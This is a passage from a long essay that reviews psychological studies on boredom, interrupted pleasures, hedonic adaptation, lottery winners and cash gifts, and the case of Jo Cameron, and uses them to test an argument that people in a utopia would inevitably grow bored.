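The students were most bored when they could see the answers, less bored when the games were random, and least bored when they could learn the pattern. This only roughly fits Schmidhuber's theory that learning progress makes things fun, because by his measure pure noise should be just as dull as something completely known. The students also became more bored as the hour went on in all three kinds of game.

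In the next experiment, 20 students could leave any game at any time and start another, and their points counted toward a bonus of up to $7. They stayed longest in the games with a pattern to learn. They soon left the games that showed them the answers, even though these paid best. The paper's statistical tests fit a sample of 24 better than one of 20, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The students gave up easy rewards for the chance of a harder game, but they didn't need a game that punished them, so their sacrifice was much smaller than the horrible events in the LessWrong thread.

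The third experiment is less encouraging for a utopia. Geana and colleagues gave 40 students the same 20-minute gambling task but told them different things about what they would do next. Students who expected to watch an interesting video found the task more boring than students who expected to count the words in an article about mathematical typography. Agrawal and colleagues' theory would predict this, because in their account boredom reflects the value of what a person could be doing instead. In a world full of attractive alternatives, people might therefore feel restless whatever they were doing.

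However, the students in this experiment had to finish the task before they could watch the video, whereas people in a utopia could usually go straight to whatever they preferred. The experiment also didn't test the harder case of somebody with so many good options that each one spoils the others, and it had only about ten students in each group.

### Too easy, too hard or pointless

Learning may still be boring if it seems pointless. Westgate and Wilson (2018), in *Boring Thoughts and Bored Minds*, propose that people get bored when they can't keep their attention on what they are doing or when it doesn't serve anything they care about, and that either problem alone is enough. Attention can fail because a task is too easy or because it is too hard for the mental resources someone has available.

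Westgate's *Why Boredom Is Interesting* reports experiments in which difficulty paying attention and a lack of meaning each made people bored. The kind of boredom also affected whether people then preferred something interesting or something merely enjoyable. An AI would therefore be mistaken to treat all boredom as a shortage of entertainment.

These results link the complaint that nothing in utopia would hold people's attention to the complaint that nothing there would seem worth doing. A retired surgeon who thinks golf is pointless may be able to concentrate on it for a while, but its pointlessness could eventually bore him. If so, games of exactly the right difficulty would solve only part of the problem, and the commenter who worried about a machine that had already discovered everything would have a better case.

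Neither the challenge nor the sense of purpose that relieves boredom requires misery. A piano teacher can choose a piece that is slightly too hard for her pupil, and the pupil can care about playing it well even though no one's life depends on it. Some work, such as firefighting, matters only because things go wrong, and people who love it would lose something in a safer world. But this would be a general argument for preserving dangers like fire only if those people couldn't care about anything else.

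### Breaks in the middle of a pleasure

Kim (2023), in a dissertation on how the arrangement of consumption affects enjoyment, notes that researchers have seen people enjoy art, videos and food less with repeated exposure. A brief pause can slow this decline.

*Interrupted Consumption* (Nelson and Meyvis, 2008) found across six studies that a break made pleasant experiences more enjoyable and unpleasant ones more irritating. In one of these studies, as described in *Give It Up* (Quoidbach and Dunn, 2013), people rated a three-minute massage more highly, and would pay more to repeat it, if it stopped for 20 seconds in the middle. The finding about unpleasant experiences is relevant to the remark that hell would become bearable. If a break also interrupts people's adaptation to something bad, a hell with occasional relief could be harder to endure than a steady one.

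Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, then tried the same thing with television. Four of their six studies compared students who watched a program straight through with students who watched it with interruptions:

| What they watched | Viewers | What interrupted it | Rating without a break | Rating with a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
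| An episode of *Taxi* | 87 | Ordinary commercials | −0.90 | 0.92 |
| An animated sword fight | 102 | A commercial that people liked about as much | 4.47 | 5.38 |
| A documentary about ducks | 140 | Two commercials that everyone saw at some point | 3.54 | 4.13 |
| Documentaries about bison and deserts | About 130 | Each other | 4.62 | 5.20 |

Viewers of *Taxi* compared it with another comedy on a scale from −5 to 5, viewers of the sword fight compared it with another clip on a seven-point scale, and the others used nine-point scales. The differences were about a third to two thirds of a standard deviation. The two documentary results only narrowly passed the usual test for statistical significance, so the pattern is more convincing than any single result.

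Contrast with bad commercials can't explain the results for the sword fight or the duck documentary, though it might explain why *Taxi* seemed better. In the sword fight experiment, people liked the commercial about as much as the program. In the duck experiment, all the students saw the same two commercials, either one before the documentary and one after it or both in the middle. Students who watched without a break rated the first half of the documentary 4.06 and the second half 3.53. With breaks, the ratings were 4.14 and 3.94, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

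The last study in the table used no commercials. Some students watched the whole bison film and then the whole desert film, or the reverse. Others watched half of each and then the other half of each, so everyone saw the same six minutes of footage. Enjoyment fell from 5.28 in the first half of the session to 4.48 in the second for students who watched each film straight through, and went from 5.28 to 5.41 for those who switched between films.

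Breaks don't always increase enjoyment, so a utopia would not need to interrupt every pleasure. In an online study of Bollywood dance scenes, 98 people between 18 and 35 provided usable ratings. They rated a large, orderly group dance 3.41 without interruption and 5.35 with two commercials in the middle. Breaks made no clear difference to ratings of a faster scene in which two men competed for a woman's attention (5.38 without breaks and 5.15 with them). People's enjoyment of that scene hadn't faded much even without breaks.

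### A week without chocolate

Quoidbach and Dunn tested a longer break by having 55 students at the University of British Columbia eat a piece of chocolate in the laboratory and come back a week later to eat another. During the week, 16 ate no chocolate, 18 took home about two pounds of it with instructions to eat as much as they comfortably could, and 21 did as they pleased.

After the second piece, the students rated their good mood on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had abstained averaged 3.07, those given the two pounds of chocolate averaged 2.56, and those given no instructions about eating chocolate averaged 2.64. The gap between the first two groups is about 0.6 standard deviations. The abstainers also savored the chocolate more (5.08 on a seven-point scale, against 4.03 and 4.31). Their mood after eating was only slightly better than it had been the week before, and the difference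 could be chance. So abstaining seems to have prevented a decline in pleasure rather than increased it.

Students given two pounds of free chocolate ate it on about six days of the week, and students left alone ate it on about three, yet their moods after the second tasting were almost the same. If pleasure faded steadily with every repetition, the first group should have been in a clearly worse mood. Some of the decline between tastings may also have had little to do with chocolate, because students who get course credit for eating a sweet are probably more amused by it the first time.

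A more serious problem is that nine students never came back, including seven of the 23 who started in the group that gave up chocolate. Quoidbach and Dunn found no differences between those who left and those who stayed on measures from the first session, but the students who dropped out may have been the ones who hated abstaining.

The chocolate experiment measured the pleasure of one piece of chocolate at the end of the week, not the pleasure the abstainers had missed on the days before. Someone who wanted the most total pleasure might still do better to eat chocolate every day and enjoy each piece a little less.

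### Variety and uncertainty

While people wait for an old pleasure to recover, they can enjoy something else. *Is Variety the Spice of Life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) reports three experiments in which the value of variety depended on how fast people consumed things. People preferred a mixture to repeating even their favorite when one item followed another without a pause, but they preferred to repeat the favorite when the pace was slower. This supports Fischer's claim that people can go on enjoying repeatable pleasures if they space them out. It also means a utopia would need less novelty, since a person with enough time between concerts may not need new music for each one.

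Even remembered variety may help. *Variety Amnesia* (Galak, Redden and Kruger, 2009) found that people who were tired of something recovered faster when asked to recall other things of that kind they had enjoyed. This worked for music, food and friends. Thinking about unrelated subjects, such as celebrities, didn't have the same effect, according to ScienceBlog. People rarely recalled the variety unless someone prompted them. Recalling it would presumably help someone who has had a varied life more than it would help Peer at his lathe, unless he thought back to his comic operas.

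People are also drawn to uncertainty. Eder and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could pass the time by clicking prank pens. They clicked most often on pens that might shock them, and less often on pens that certainly would. Students in a study by Geana and colleagues found random numbers less boring than numbers they already knew. These experiments suggest that being able to predict everything is dull, though neither shows that uncertainty keeps a pleasure fresh for long. A utopia could leave plenty of harmless things uncertain, such as who will win at cards.

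*Bored?*, a feature from the International Society for the Science of Existential Psychology, points out that the usual remedies for fading pleasure amount to taking a break from its source and enjoying something new instead. This is a fair criticism if the question is whether one pleasure can last without a break. But a utopia would contain more than one pleasure, and the experiment with documentaries about bison and deserts suggests that two can be enough to sustain enjoyment for an afternoon.

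### Whether going without counts as something bad

A defender of the second premise might say these remedies all prove it. Commercials are annoying, and going without chocolate is a small deprivation, so the pleasure lasted only because something bad interrupted it.

The television studies are the best evidence against this. An interruption helped even when people liked it as much as the program, and even when it was another documentary. So the interruption didn't have to be bad, and its benefit seems to have come from the change. In the last study, people's enjoyment held steady when a series of entirely pleasant events came in one order, but not when the same events came in a different order. That is a direct counterexample to the second premise, though only over six minutes.

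The chocolate experiment comes closer to supporting the defender, because going without chocolate can be unpleasant, and some students may have found it too unpleasant to continue. But if skipping dessert counts as a bad event, the second premise is as small a problem for utopia as it was when hunger and lost chess games counted. An AI following CEV could also let people choose their own abstinence, as Catholics do at Lent.

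These experiments also expose an assumption in the proof that pleasant surprise can't stay above zero on average, which is that people's expectations fall only when they are disappointed. Under that assumption, any renewed delight requires an equal amount of disappointment. Nelson and colleagues explain their results with two findings from older research on habituation, neither of which requires disappointment. People's response to something tends to recover when they don't encounter it for a while, and a new stimulus can speed up the recovery.

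Suppose a woman has got so used to a song worth 8 that she expects exactly 8 from it. She spends a month listening to other music, and her expectation drifts down to 6.5, halfway back to its original 5. When she hears the song again, she gets a pleasant surprise of 1.5 without having suffered anything. She could repeat this with a few dozen songs for as long as her expectations kept drifting back. Whether they would depends on memory and may differ between songs and, for example, a large salary.

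### Pleasures that people wouldn't choose for themselves

People were bad at predicting most of these effects. Nelson and colleagues described the *Taxi* experiment to 74 other students, who expected commercials to make the episode worse, predicting ratings of −1.86 with commercials and 0.35 without on the same scale from −5 to 5. Those who watched the episode rated it higher with commercials. People also expected the duck documentary to be less enjoyable with commercials. Nelson and Meyvis found that people avoided breaks in pleasant experiences and chose breaks in unpleasant ones.

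If people designed a utopia by voting on its features, they might therefore remove every interruption and enjoy the result less. This would be the same kind of mistake Fred made about the boxes, which an AI following CEV is supposed to correct.

The correction also seems easy to explain, so in Yudkowsky's terms it is a short distance from people's present wishes. *Anticipating Adaptation to Products* (2008) reports that consumers often fail to foresee that they will enjoy a product less over time. They already believe that novelty wears off, but the idea doesn't occur to them when they choose. When the researchers drew their attention to how long they would be using the product, they remembered it, and this affected their choices.

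An AI could tell people about the effect and let them decide when to take a break, rather than inserting commercials into everybody's evenings. People may reasonably object to someone managing their pleasures, even when this increases their enjoyment.

### From minutes to years

All of these pleasures were small, and most of the experiments ended within an hour, so it is hard to know how far the results extend to a house, a marriage or the absence of disease. Enjoyment also faded only partially. It fell by about half a point on a nine-point scale over the three minutes of the duck documentary, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have leveled off or kept falling during a longer film.

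Recovery isn't always quick, either. Galak, Redden and Kruger had people listen to the chorus of their favorite song 20 times, and even three weeks later they seemed to have recovered little of their enjoyment. But Epstein, Carr and colleagues (2011) found that people who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks didn't tire of it. The results may differ because the meals were a week apart from the start. It might be easier to keep a pleasure fresh than to revive it after people have had far too much, in which case spacing pleasures out should be a higher priority in a utopia than restoring them.

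Most of the participants were students at North American universities, and their age may matter. In a study of 107 people between 18 and 67, Nelson and colleagues again used the sword fight, with a commercial that was less enjoyable than the film. People aged 35 or younger enjoyed the film more with the interruption than without it (6.2 against 5.2 on a nine-point scale), while those over 35 enjoyed it less (5.7 against 6.4). The difference between the age groups was only marginally significant for enjoyment, but it was clearer in how much people said they would pay for a DVD of similar films. Nelson and colleagues had expected this difference because earlier research suggested that people need less stimulation as they get older.

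If that is right, experiments on students may exaggerate how quickly the inhabitants of a utopia would get bored, since most of them would eventually be much older than any student. But the older participants had aging brains. If the need for stimulation falls because the brain ages, people whose brains an AI kept at 25 might stay as restless as 25-year-olds.

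## Long-run studies of people whose lives improved

For about fifty years, psychologists and economists have studied people after larger improvements in their lives, such as a marriage or a lottery win. For the first thirty, most of them thought the habituation argument was more or less right in its first premise, that a lasting good state stops pleasing us.

### Where the hedonic treadmill came from

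Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, trace the idea to research on perception. In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a weight against a kind of average of the weights they have lifted before. A box that feels heavy to someone used to light objects will feel light after a week of moving furniture. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this to happiness in 1971, arguing that each good thing raises the standard by which people judge the next, so people drift back to neutral and can stay pleased only if new good things keep arriving. They called this the hedonic treadmill. They also concluded that the happiest adults would be those who had a moderately unhappy childhood and remembered it now and then. Forty years later, the LessWrong commenter made a stronger version of this claim about horrible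 events.

Another theory from the period, by Allen Parducci, gives this idea some support. He thought people judge an event partly by where it falls between the worst and the best they have known. Suppose a woman's experiences have ranged from 5 to 9. A dinner worth 7 is halfway up her range. If she has also had a day worth 1, the same dinner is three quarters of the way up. So a bad memory can make ordinary pleasures seem better. One may be enough, and anyone who moved from Earth to a utopia would bring several. A spectacular day has the opposite effect. If her experiences had ranged from 5 to 13, the dinner would be only a quarter of the way up.

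At least one early theory predicted only a partial return to neutral. Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974 that a pleasant feeling peaks soon after its cause appears, fades, and then levels off above neutral for as long as the cause remains.

The idea of a set point came from research on twins. In 1996, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated that genes account for about 80% of the differences between people in the stable part of their well-being. They suggested that trying to be happier might be "as futile as trying to be taller". Luhmann and Intelisano point out that most studies of well-being as a whole, not just the stable part, put heritability between 30% and 40%. Heritability also depends on how much circumstances vary in the population studied, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if everyone's circumstances changed. Height is highly heritable, yet people in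 many countries have grown taller than their great-grandparents because they ate better.

### Twenty-two lottery winners

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is a study that Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published in 1978. They compared winners of the Illinois State Lottery with people from the same areas and with people whom accidents had paralyzed. Everyone rated their happiness, and their enjoyment of everyday things such as eating breakfast, on a scale from 0 to 5:

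| | Number of people | Present happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 22 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, though many readers took this to mean that people adapt to almost anything. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) put the gap at about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. The victims' average was above the middle of the scale, which surprised people because they had expected the victims to be more miserable. It doesn't show that the victims had recovered.

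The winners' ratings can't show adaptation because nobody measured their happiness before they won. If lottery players are generally less happy than their neighbors, equal ratings afterwards would mean that the money had helped a lot. We can't rule this out because the comparison group came from the phone book, not from people who had bought tickets and lost. The ratings also can't distinguish winners who were thrilled and got used to it from winners who were never thrilled.

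The study was also very small. Its prizes averaged $1.18 million in 2011 dollars, and Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) calculated in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* that the study's result is consistent with the prizes having any effect from a fall in happiness of about 0.4 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.7.

The ratings of everyday pleasures are more relevant to the second premise, that good things stay pleasant only if bad ones interrupt them. The winners enjoyed breakfast less than the comparison group did, as Parducci's theory predicts. But if contrast with something terrible makes small pleasures more enjoyable, the accident victims should have enjoyed them most, and they didn't. The evidence is weak, because the study included so few people and the injuries may have spoiled some of those pleasures directly.

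### Following the same people for years

To observe adaptation, researchers needed to ask the same large group of people the same questions every year, while some of them married, lost jobs or fell ill. A German household survey has asked about life satisfaction every year since 1984, and other countries have similar surveys.

Diener and colleagues used these surveys to revise the treadmill theory. Most people are happier than neutral. In one international survey, 80% said they were very or quite happy, and most Amish, Maasai and Greenlandic Inughuit are also above neutral. Some people's baselines also change. Over 17 years, 24% of the Germans had a significant change in satisfaction, and 9% changed by about two standard deviations or more.

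What happens after an event depends on the event. This is how life satisfaction changes on average:

| Event | Usual course of life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Marriage | Rises around the wedding, then returns to its earlier level within a few years |
| Birth of a child | Returns to its earlier level within a few years |
| Divorce | Already low beforehand; studies disagree about the recovery |
| Death of a spouse | Recovers most of the way, but takes about eight years |
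| Unemployment | Stays lower, even for many who find new work |
| Complete disability | Falls by about 1.2 standard deviations, with little recovery |

Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2011), in *Subjective Well-Being and Adaptation to Life Events*, combined results from 188 publications on eight kinds of event, covering 65,911 people. They found that most events affected how people judged their lives more strongly and consistently than they affected moods. The effects also didn't match how desirable people think each event is. The birth of a child, for example, tends to lower life satisfaction for a while.

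Studies disagree about whether people fully adapt to divorce, which shows how much the results depend on the starting point. Diener and colleagues report a lasting drop in satisfaction. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used twenty years of the German survey and couldn't rule out complete adaptation to divorce, widowhood, marriage, childbirth or being laid off, though they found little adaptation to unemployment among men. Many couples are unhappy for years before they divorce, so a researcher who uses the last year of the marriage as the baseline will see a better recovery than one who uses the fifth year before it.

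People also differ widely from the average. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied more than 24,000 people over 15 years. On average, those who married drifted back toward their earlier satisfaction. But people who had reacted most positively to the wedding tended to be above their old level many years later, while others were permanently less satisfied. The changes after marriage varied almost as much from person to person as satisfaction had beforehand. People who were less satisfied before marrying gained more, perhaps because the happiest already had plenty of company. If people's brains automatically canceled the effects of good fortune, we would expect their reactions to be much more alike.

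Even when people's average life satisfaction returns to its earlier level after marriage, some of the benefit may last. Suppose a man rates his life 7.2 before his wedding, 7.7 in the year of the wedding and 7.2 five years later. If similar men who stayed single fell from 7.2 to 6.9 over the same period, he is still 0.3 better off for having married. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 2012 study by Stevie Yap, Ivana Anusic and Richard Lucas that found this pattern when it compared married people with similar people who hadn't married. *Testing Set-Point Theory in a Swiss National Sample* (Anusic, Yap and Lucas, 2014) then found that changes after marriage and disability lasted fairly long after allowing for the effects of aging.

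The evidence on marriage also needs careful reading because marriages themselves can change. VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events* points out that married life may really be more fun in the first few years, before couples run out of things to say and discover each other's irritating habits. In that case, the couple may be as able to enjoy a good marriage as ever. A utopia would need different remedies for a dull marriage and a lost capacity for enjoyment, since better conversation could help the marriage but wouldn't help people who had stopped enjoying good conversation.

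*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compared the life satisfaction people predicted soon after a major event with what they reported five years later. The predictions were systematically wrong, at least partly because people hadn't expected to adapt to marriage, widowhood, unemployment or disability. Newcomers to a utopia would probably make the same mistake in their first year, so an AI following CEV shouldn't rely on their early enthusiasm to predict how satisfied they will be later.

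### Swedish lottery winners up to 22 years later

Money is easier to study than marriage because an extra thousand dollars a year doesn't change over time the way a spouse can. Lotteries are especially useful because luck decides who gets the money. Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after they had won, or failed to win, a large prize. In one lottery, they compared each big winner with four people of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets that month. In two other lotteries, they compared people who had won prizes of different sizes under the same rules. The letter with the survey didn't mention lotteries, and the researchers had published their analysis plan before they saw any answers.

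A $100,000 prize raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and satisfaction with personal finances by 0.067 standard deviations. The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were positive but too small to distinguish from zero.

The effect is only 0.07 points mainly because $100,000 adds little to what winners can spend each year, rather than because the gain has worn off. Spread over twenty years, the prize comes to about $6,000 a year, and many winners do spend slowly. The gain in life satisfaction is about what we would expect from comparing Swedes whose incomes differ by that much, and about as large as the benefit of cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a daily commute.

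Lindqvist and colleagues found little sign that the gain in life satisfaction wore off. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations, slightly larger than for the whole group. Only the gain in financial satisfaction seemed to shrink with time. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people who won in different years may differ in other ways. The researchers also surveyed nobody within five years of winning, when winners may have been much more excited. Their results are therefore compatible with considerable fading early on, but not with complete adaptation.

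That conclusion applies to how winners judge their lives, but it is less certain whether they feel better from day to day. The true effect on happiness could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.04 standard deviations. For people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the estimate was 0.038, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Earlier lottery studies reported much bigger gains in mental health, but Lindqvist and colleagues think those studies were too small to be reliable. They calculate that one of the studies had about a 6.5% chance of detecting a realistic effect, and that a significant result from such a study would exaggerate the effect almost sevenfold on average.

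A defender of the first premise could reasonably say that mood is what matters, because a state can stop pleasing people even though they still approve of it. A winner asked in a survey how satisfied she is with her life may think of her bank balance, but she probably doesn't think of it while washing the dishes. Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler suggested that a condition keeps affecting people's well-being for as long as it draws their attention. This would explain why people get used to having money but not to being disabled or out of work, since a bad back draws attention during the day in a way that savings don't. Diener and colleagues noted in 2006 that nobody had yet rigorously tested such theories.

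### Gifts of cash

Researchers who give people money can follow them from the first month. In *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, Dwyer and Dunn (2022) studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. Bendix reports in *Small study suggests money can buy happiness* that the recipients had to spend the money within three months, and that 100 other people received nothing. The recipients became happier than the comparison group and were still happier after six months. The gains were larger in poorer countries, but people with household incomes of up to $123,000 also benefited. In a follow-up, *Money buys happiness in different ways depending on where you live* (2025), the University of British Columbia reported on 3,225 things the recipients had bought. People were still getting happiness from their purchases months later.

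Other cash gifts have helped less. In the experiment reported in *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues randomly assigned 5,243 poor Americans to receive $2,000, $500 or nothing. The money was worth up to two months' income for a typical household. Recipients spent more, but surveys over the next 15 weeks found no improvement in their psychological well-being, finances or health. This result provides little evidence about adaptation, because there was no early gain to fade.

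A longer American trial is better evidence for the first premise. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress at first, but by the second year they had no detectable benefit for mental health, even though the payments continued. Either the recipients got used to the money or other troubles offset its benefit.

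These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Dwyer and Dunn relied partly on life satisfaction, which responds to circumstances more than mood does, while the three-year trial measured distress. Six months may also be too short for a gain to fade, and recipients who had to spend $10,000 in three months probably had many new purchases to enjoy. The size of the gift also matters, since $10,000 can change a poor family's life in a way that $500 can't. *Does Money Buy Happiness?* reports that regular payments to women in poor households in rural Zambia raised the women's happiness by 7.5 to 10 percentage points.

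How people spend the money may matter too. Luhmann and Intelisano describe Sonja Lyubomirsky and Kennon Sheldon's theory that variety and appreciation slow adaptation. Under this theory, a man who spends a pay raise only on restaurants will soon treat good restaurants as normal, while one who spends it on many different things will get used to it more slowly. A short study that followed people over time gave the theory some initial support. The theory also fits the laboratory results on variety, but nobody has shown that varied spending keeps a pay raise enjoyable for decades.

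### Free time that nobody needs

In the solved world Bostrom describes, nobody would have to work. Retired and unemployed people already live a little like that, but on average they fare very differently from each other. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier research in which life satisfaction fell at first after retirement and then rose, but consistently fell after job loss. People don't seem to get used to losing jobs, either. *Does it Really Feel the Same?* (Luhmann and Eid, 2009) found that satisfaction generally dropped further when people became unemployed again.

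Since both groups have plenty of free time, free time alone probably isn't what makes unemployed people unhappy. They have also lost income and standing, usually against their will, and many feel that nobody wants what they can do. A utopia could easily replace the income, but it would have more trouble removing the feeling of being unwanted, which is close to Bostrom's deep redundancy. These studies don't show how much of the harm comes from lost income and how much from feeling unwanted.

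Lottery winners come closer to having both money and free time they chose. The Swedish winners worked modestly fewer hours for years after winning. They also seemed more satisfied with their spare time, though the evidence fell just short of the usual standard. But most of them kept working, so we can't learn from them what a life without any work would be like.

Retirement isn't a perfect guide to utopia either. Most retired people have spent decades at work and may enjoy the contrast, and their grandchildren or neighbors may still need them. A 25-year-old who had never needed to work, and never would, might feel differently. Questions about life satisfaction also don't measure boredom, since a retired man could be very satisfied with his life and still be bored most afternoons.

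### Whether richer generations are happier

Only the first generation in a utopia would remember life before it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues on OUPblog that each generation grows up finding its own technology normal, which he calls hedonic normalization. Because we would be miserable if we were sent to the thirteenth century, we mistakenly conclude that people who lived then must have been miserable. We also overestimate how happy future technology will make the people who grow up with it. Someone from today who woke up on a starship in the twenty-third century would be ecstatic, but people who had grown up with starships would find them normal.

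Agar thinks new technology can make the first generation that gets it much happier, and that normalization then erodes many of the benefits. One of his examples is ancient Pompeii, where dung, rotting vegetables and flies covered the streets. A modern visitor would find this much harder to bear than the Pompeians did. When a reader asked why the Pompeians would have wanted cleaner streets if they were used to dirty ones, Agar replied that normalization doesn't make conditions seem perfect. He agreed that progress makes things better, but said we exaggerate how much.

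That is a much weaker claim than the first premise, and it is more plausible for some conditions than others. People who grow up with flies may hardly notice them, but a rotten tooth still hurt a Pompeian who had grown up without dentists. Agar gives examples but no measurements, so we can't tell from his argument how much of the benefit disappears.

Comparisons between countries are a rough test of whether normalization is complete, because most people have had their whole lives to get used to the country they live in. If it were complete, long-standing differences between countries should not affect their inhabitants' happiness. But in surveys from around 2000, average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.85 in Canada and 5.14 in India. In the early 1980s, the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, on a scale from −5 to 5, was 2.33 in Canada and 0.72 in India. Diener and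 colleagues report that wealth and human rights strongly predict a country's well-being. There are exceptions, such as Mexico, which scored higher for life satisfaction than the United States, and people in different cultures may use the scales differently.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin observed that national happiness had stayed about the same while incomes rose, and economists have argued about this ever since. Diener and colleagues found that the level of a country's wealth predicts well-being much more reliably than growth in its wealth. The hedonic treadmill theory predicts the reverse, because it holds that people respond to growth and adapt to the level. But the finding also means that growth may have raised happiness less than the happiness gap between rich and poor countries suggests.

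One possible explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbors, so a rise in everyone's income doesn't make them happier. Lindqvist and colleagues admit that the Swedish lottery can't settle this, because a winner becomes richer than before and richer than the neighbors at the same time. If comparison explains Easterlin's finding, making everybody rich would do less good than the lottery results suggest. Luhmann and Intelisano add that national happiness has mostly stayed flat in stable countries but has both risen and fallen in countries that went through great economic and political changes, such as Russia and Greece. A utopia would be a far greater change than a few decades of steady growth.

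### How complete adaptation is

The first premise is too strong as a general claim about human brains. Some pleasures fade almost completely for the average person, and the boost from a wedding may be one of them. Gaining money can improve people's opinion of their lives for more than a decade, though it may do little for their mood. The premise is most believable for the day-to-day feelings of people who are already comfortable and then become richer.

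The evidence also counts against the other half of the LessWrong remark, that hell would become bearable. Unemployment and severe disability lower people's life satisfaction for years. A utopia could therefore do much of its good by preventing things that people never get used to. If it spared a woman from complete disability at 40, she might be about 1.2 standard deviations more satisfied for the next forty years than she would otherwise have been, even if she didn't wake up every morning delighted that she could walk.

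However, no one in these studies lived in anything like a utopia. The Swedish winners still grew old, fell ill and buried their parents, and they lived among people who hadn't won. The studies cover one improvement for a few people, while a utopia would improve nearly everything for everybody. The combined effect could be larger than the sum of the separate ones, for example if good health lets people enjoy their free time. It could also be smaller, if people have less to gain as their lives get better. The longest gap between a prize and the survey was 22 years, so a gain that hadn't visibly faded by then could still fade over the next two hundred years.

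## Clinical cases of unusually persistent good mood

The long-run surveys mostly report averages, which hide people whose mood barely responds to what happens to them. These people are a good test of the third premise of the habituation argument, that only an altered brain could stay content.

### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, was 66 when surgeons in Inverness operated on her right thumb. The operation usually leaves patients in a lot of pain, but she took only paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. Her doctors referred her to geneticists. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) reports that she had felt no pain from cuts and burns throughout her life, a broken wrist or a badly worn hip. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow" in the mouth.

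Her mood is unusual too. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. These questionnaires count symptoms, so they can't distinguish someone who is delighted with life from someone who is merely untroubled. Habib and colleagues also call her talkative, happy and optimistic, based on their impression rather than a measurement.

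Researchers found two genetic differences that might explain Cameron's condition. Both involve FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which the body makes and which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. One is a common variant that makes the enzyme less active. About 26% of copies of the gene have this variant, so roughly 45% of people should carry at least one. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighboring gene, which they named FAAH-OUT. Cameron's blood contained 70% more anandamide than the average for four other people. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and he feels less pain than most people but more than she does.

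In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) copied the deletion in human kidney cells, which cut the output of the FAAH gene by about half. They then compared Cameron's skin cells with those of four other women. In hers, 797 genes were at least twice as active and 348 were less than half as active. BDNF, a gene linked to mood, was ten times as active as usual. But nobody knows whether her brain shows the same pattern, and with only one patient, some of the differences may be unrelated to the deletion.

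There is good evidence that the deletion affects the enzyme, but much less that the enzyme explains her happiness. Scott Alexander's 2024 *Profile* on Astral Codex Ten, about a project inspired by Cameron, reports that a Twitter user searched UK Biobank, a large health database, and found a few other people with her pattern of mutations. None was unusually resistant to pain. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism in People With Opioid and Methamphetamine Use Disorders* (2026) found no significant link between the common variant and anxiety or depression among people addicted to opioids or methamphetamine.

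Drugs that block FAAH haven't reproduced her condition either. *The endocannabinoid system as a putative target*, a 2023 review, describes healthy volunteers who took one for ten days. The drug greatly reduced their bodily reactions to stress but only moderately reduced how bad the stress made them feel.

*The Woman without Pain* (2020), a blog post about Cameron, says that the scientists wonder how much of her character comes from her mutations. Either answer is a problem for the third premise, because if two small changes in DNA don't explain her mood, she may just have a very cheerful temperament. Small changes in DNA can have large effects on a developing brain, but she doesn't seem to have needed a strange brain to be this cheerful. NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering* mentions that she was 65 before she realized she was different from other people.

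### A happy life with little suffering in it

Cameron's life is also some evidence against the second premise, that good things stay pleasant only if bad ones interrupt them. Her first husband killed himself, and she was back at work the day after the funeral. In *A world without pain*, a 2020 profile for The New Yorker, Ariel Levy writes that Cameron has never felt extremes of rage, dread, grief, anxiety or fear. Yet she taught children with special needs, attends protests, has been married to her second husband for decades and cries at sad films. If people had to suffer badly to enjoy the rest of their lives, we would expect her to be rather flat.

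Her tears suggest that she does feel mild sadness. If that is all the contrast she needs, as a defender of the premise could argue, then the premise no longer requires anything horrible. She is also only one person, and Habib and colleagues report no measure of boredom, so we don't know whether she gets bored less often than other people.

Her condition also has drawbacks. She often smells burning flesh before she notices that she has burned herself, and arthritis deformed her thumb and destroyed much of her hip without causing her pain. She also has memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence. *Kaip palengvinti žmonių kančias?*, a report in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, quotes James Cox, a geneticist who worked on both studies of her genes. He asks where to draw the line between ending chronic pain and removing a vital warning system.

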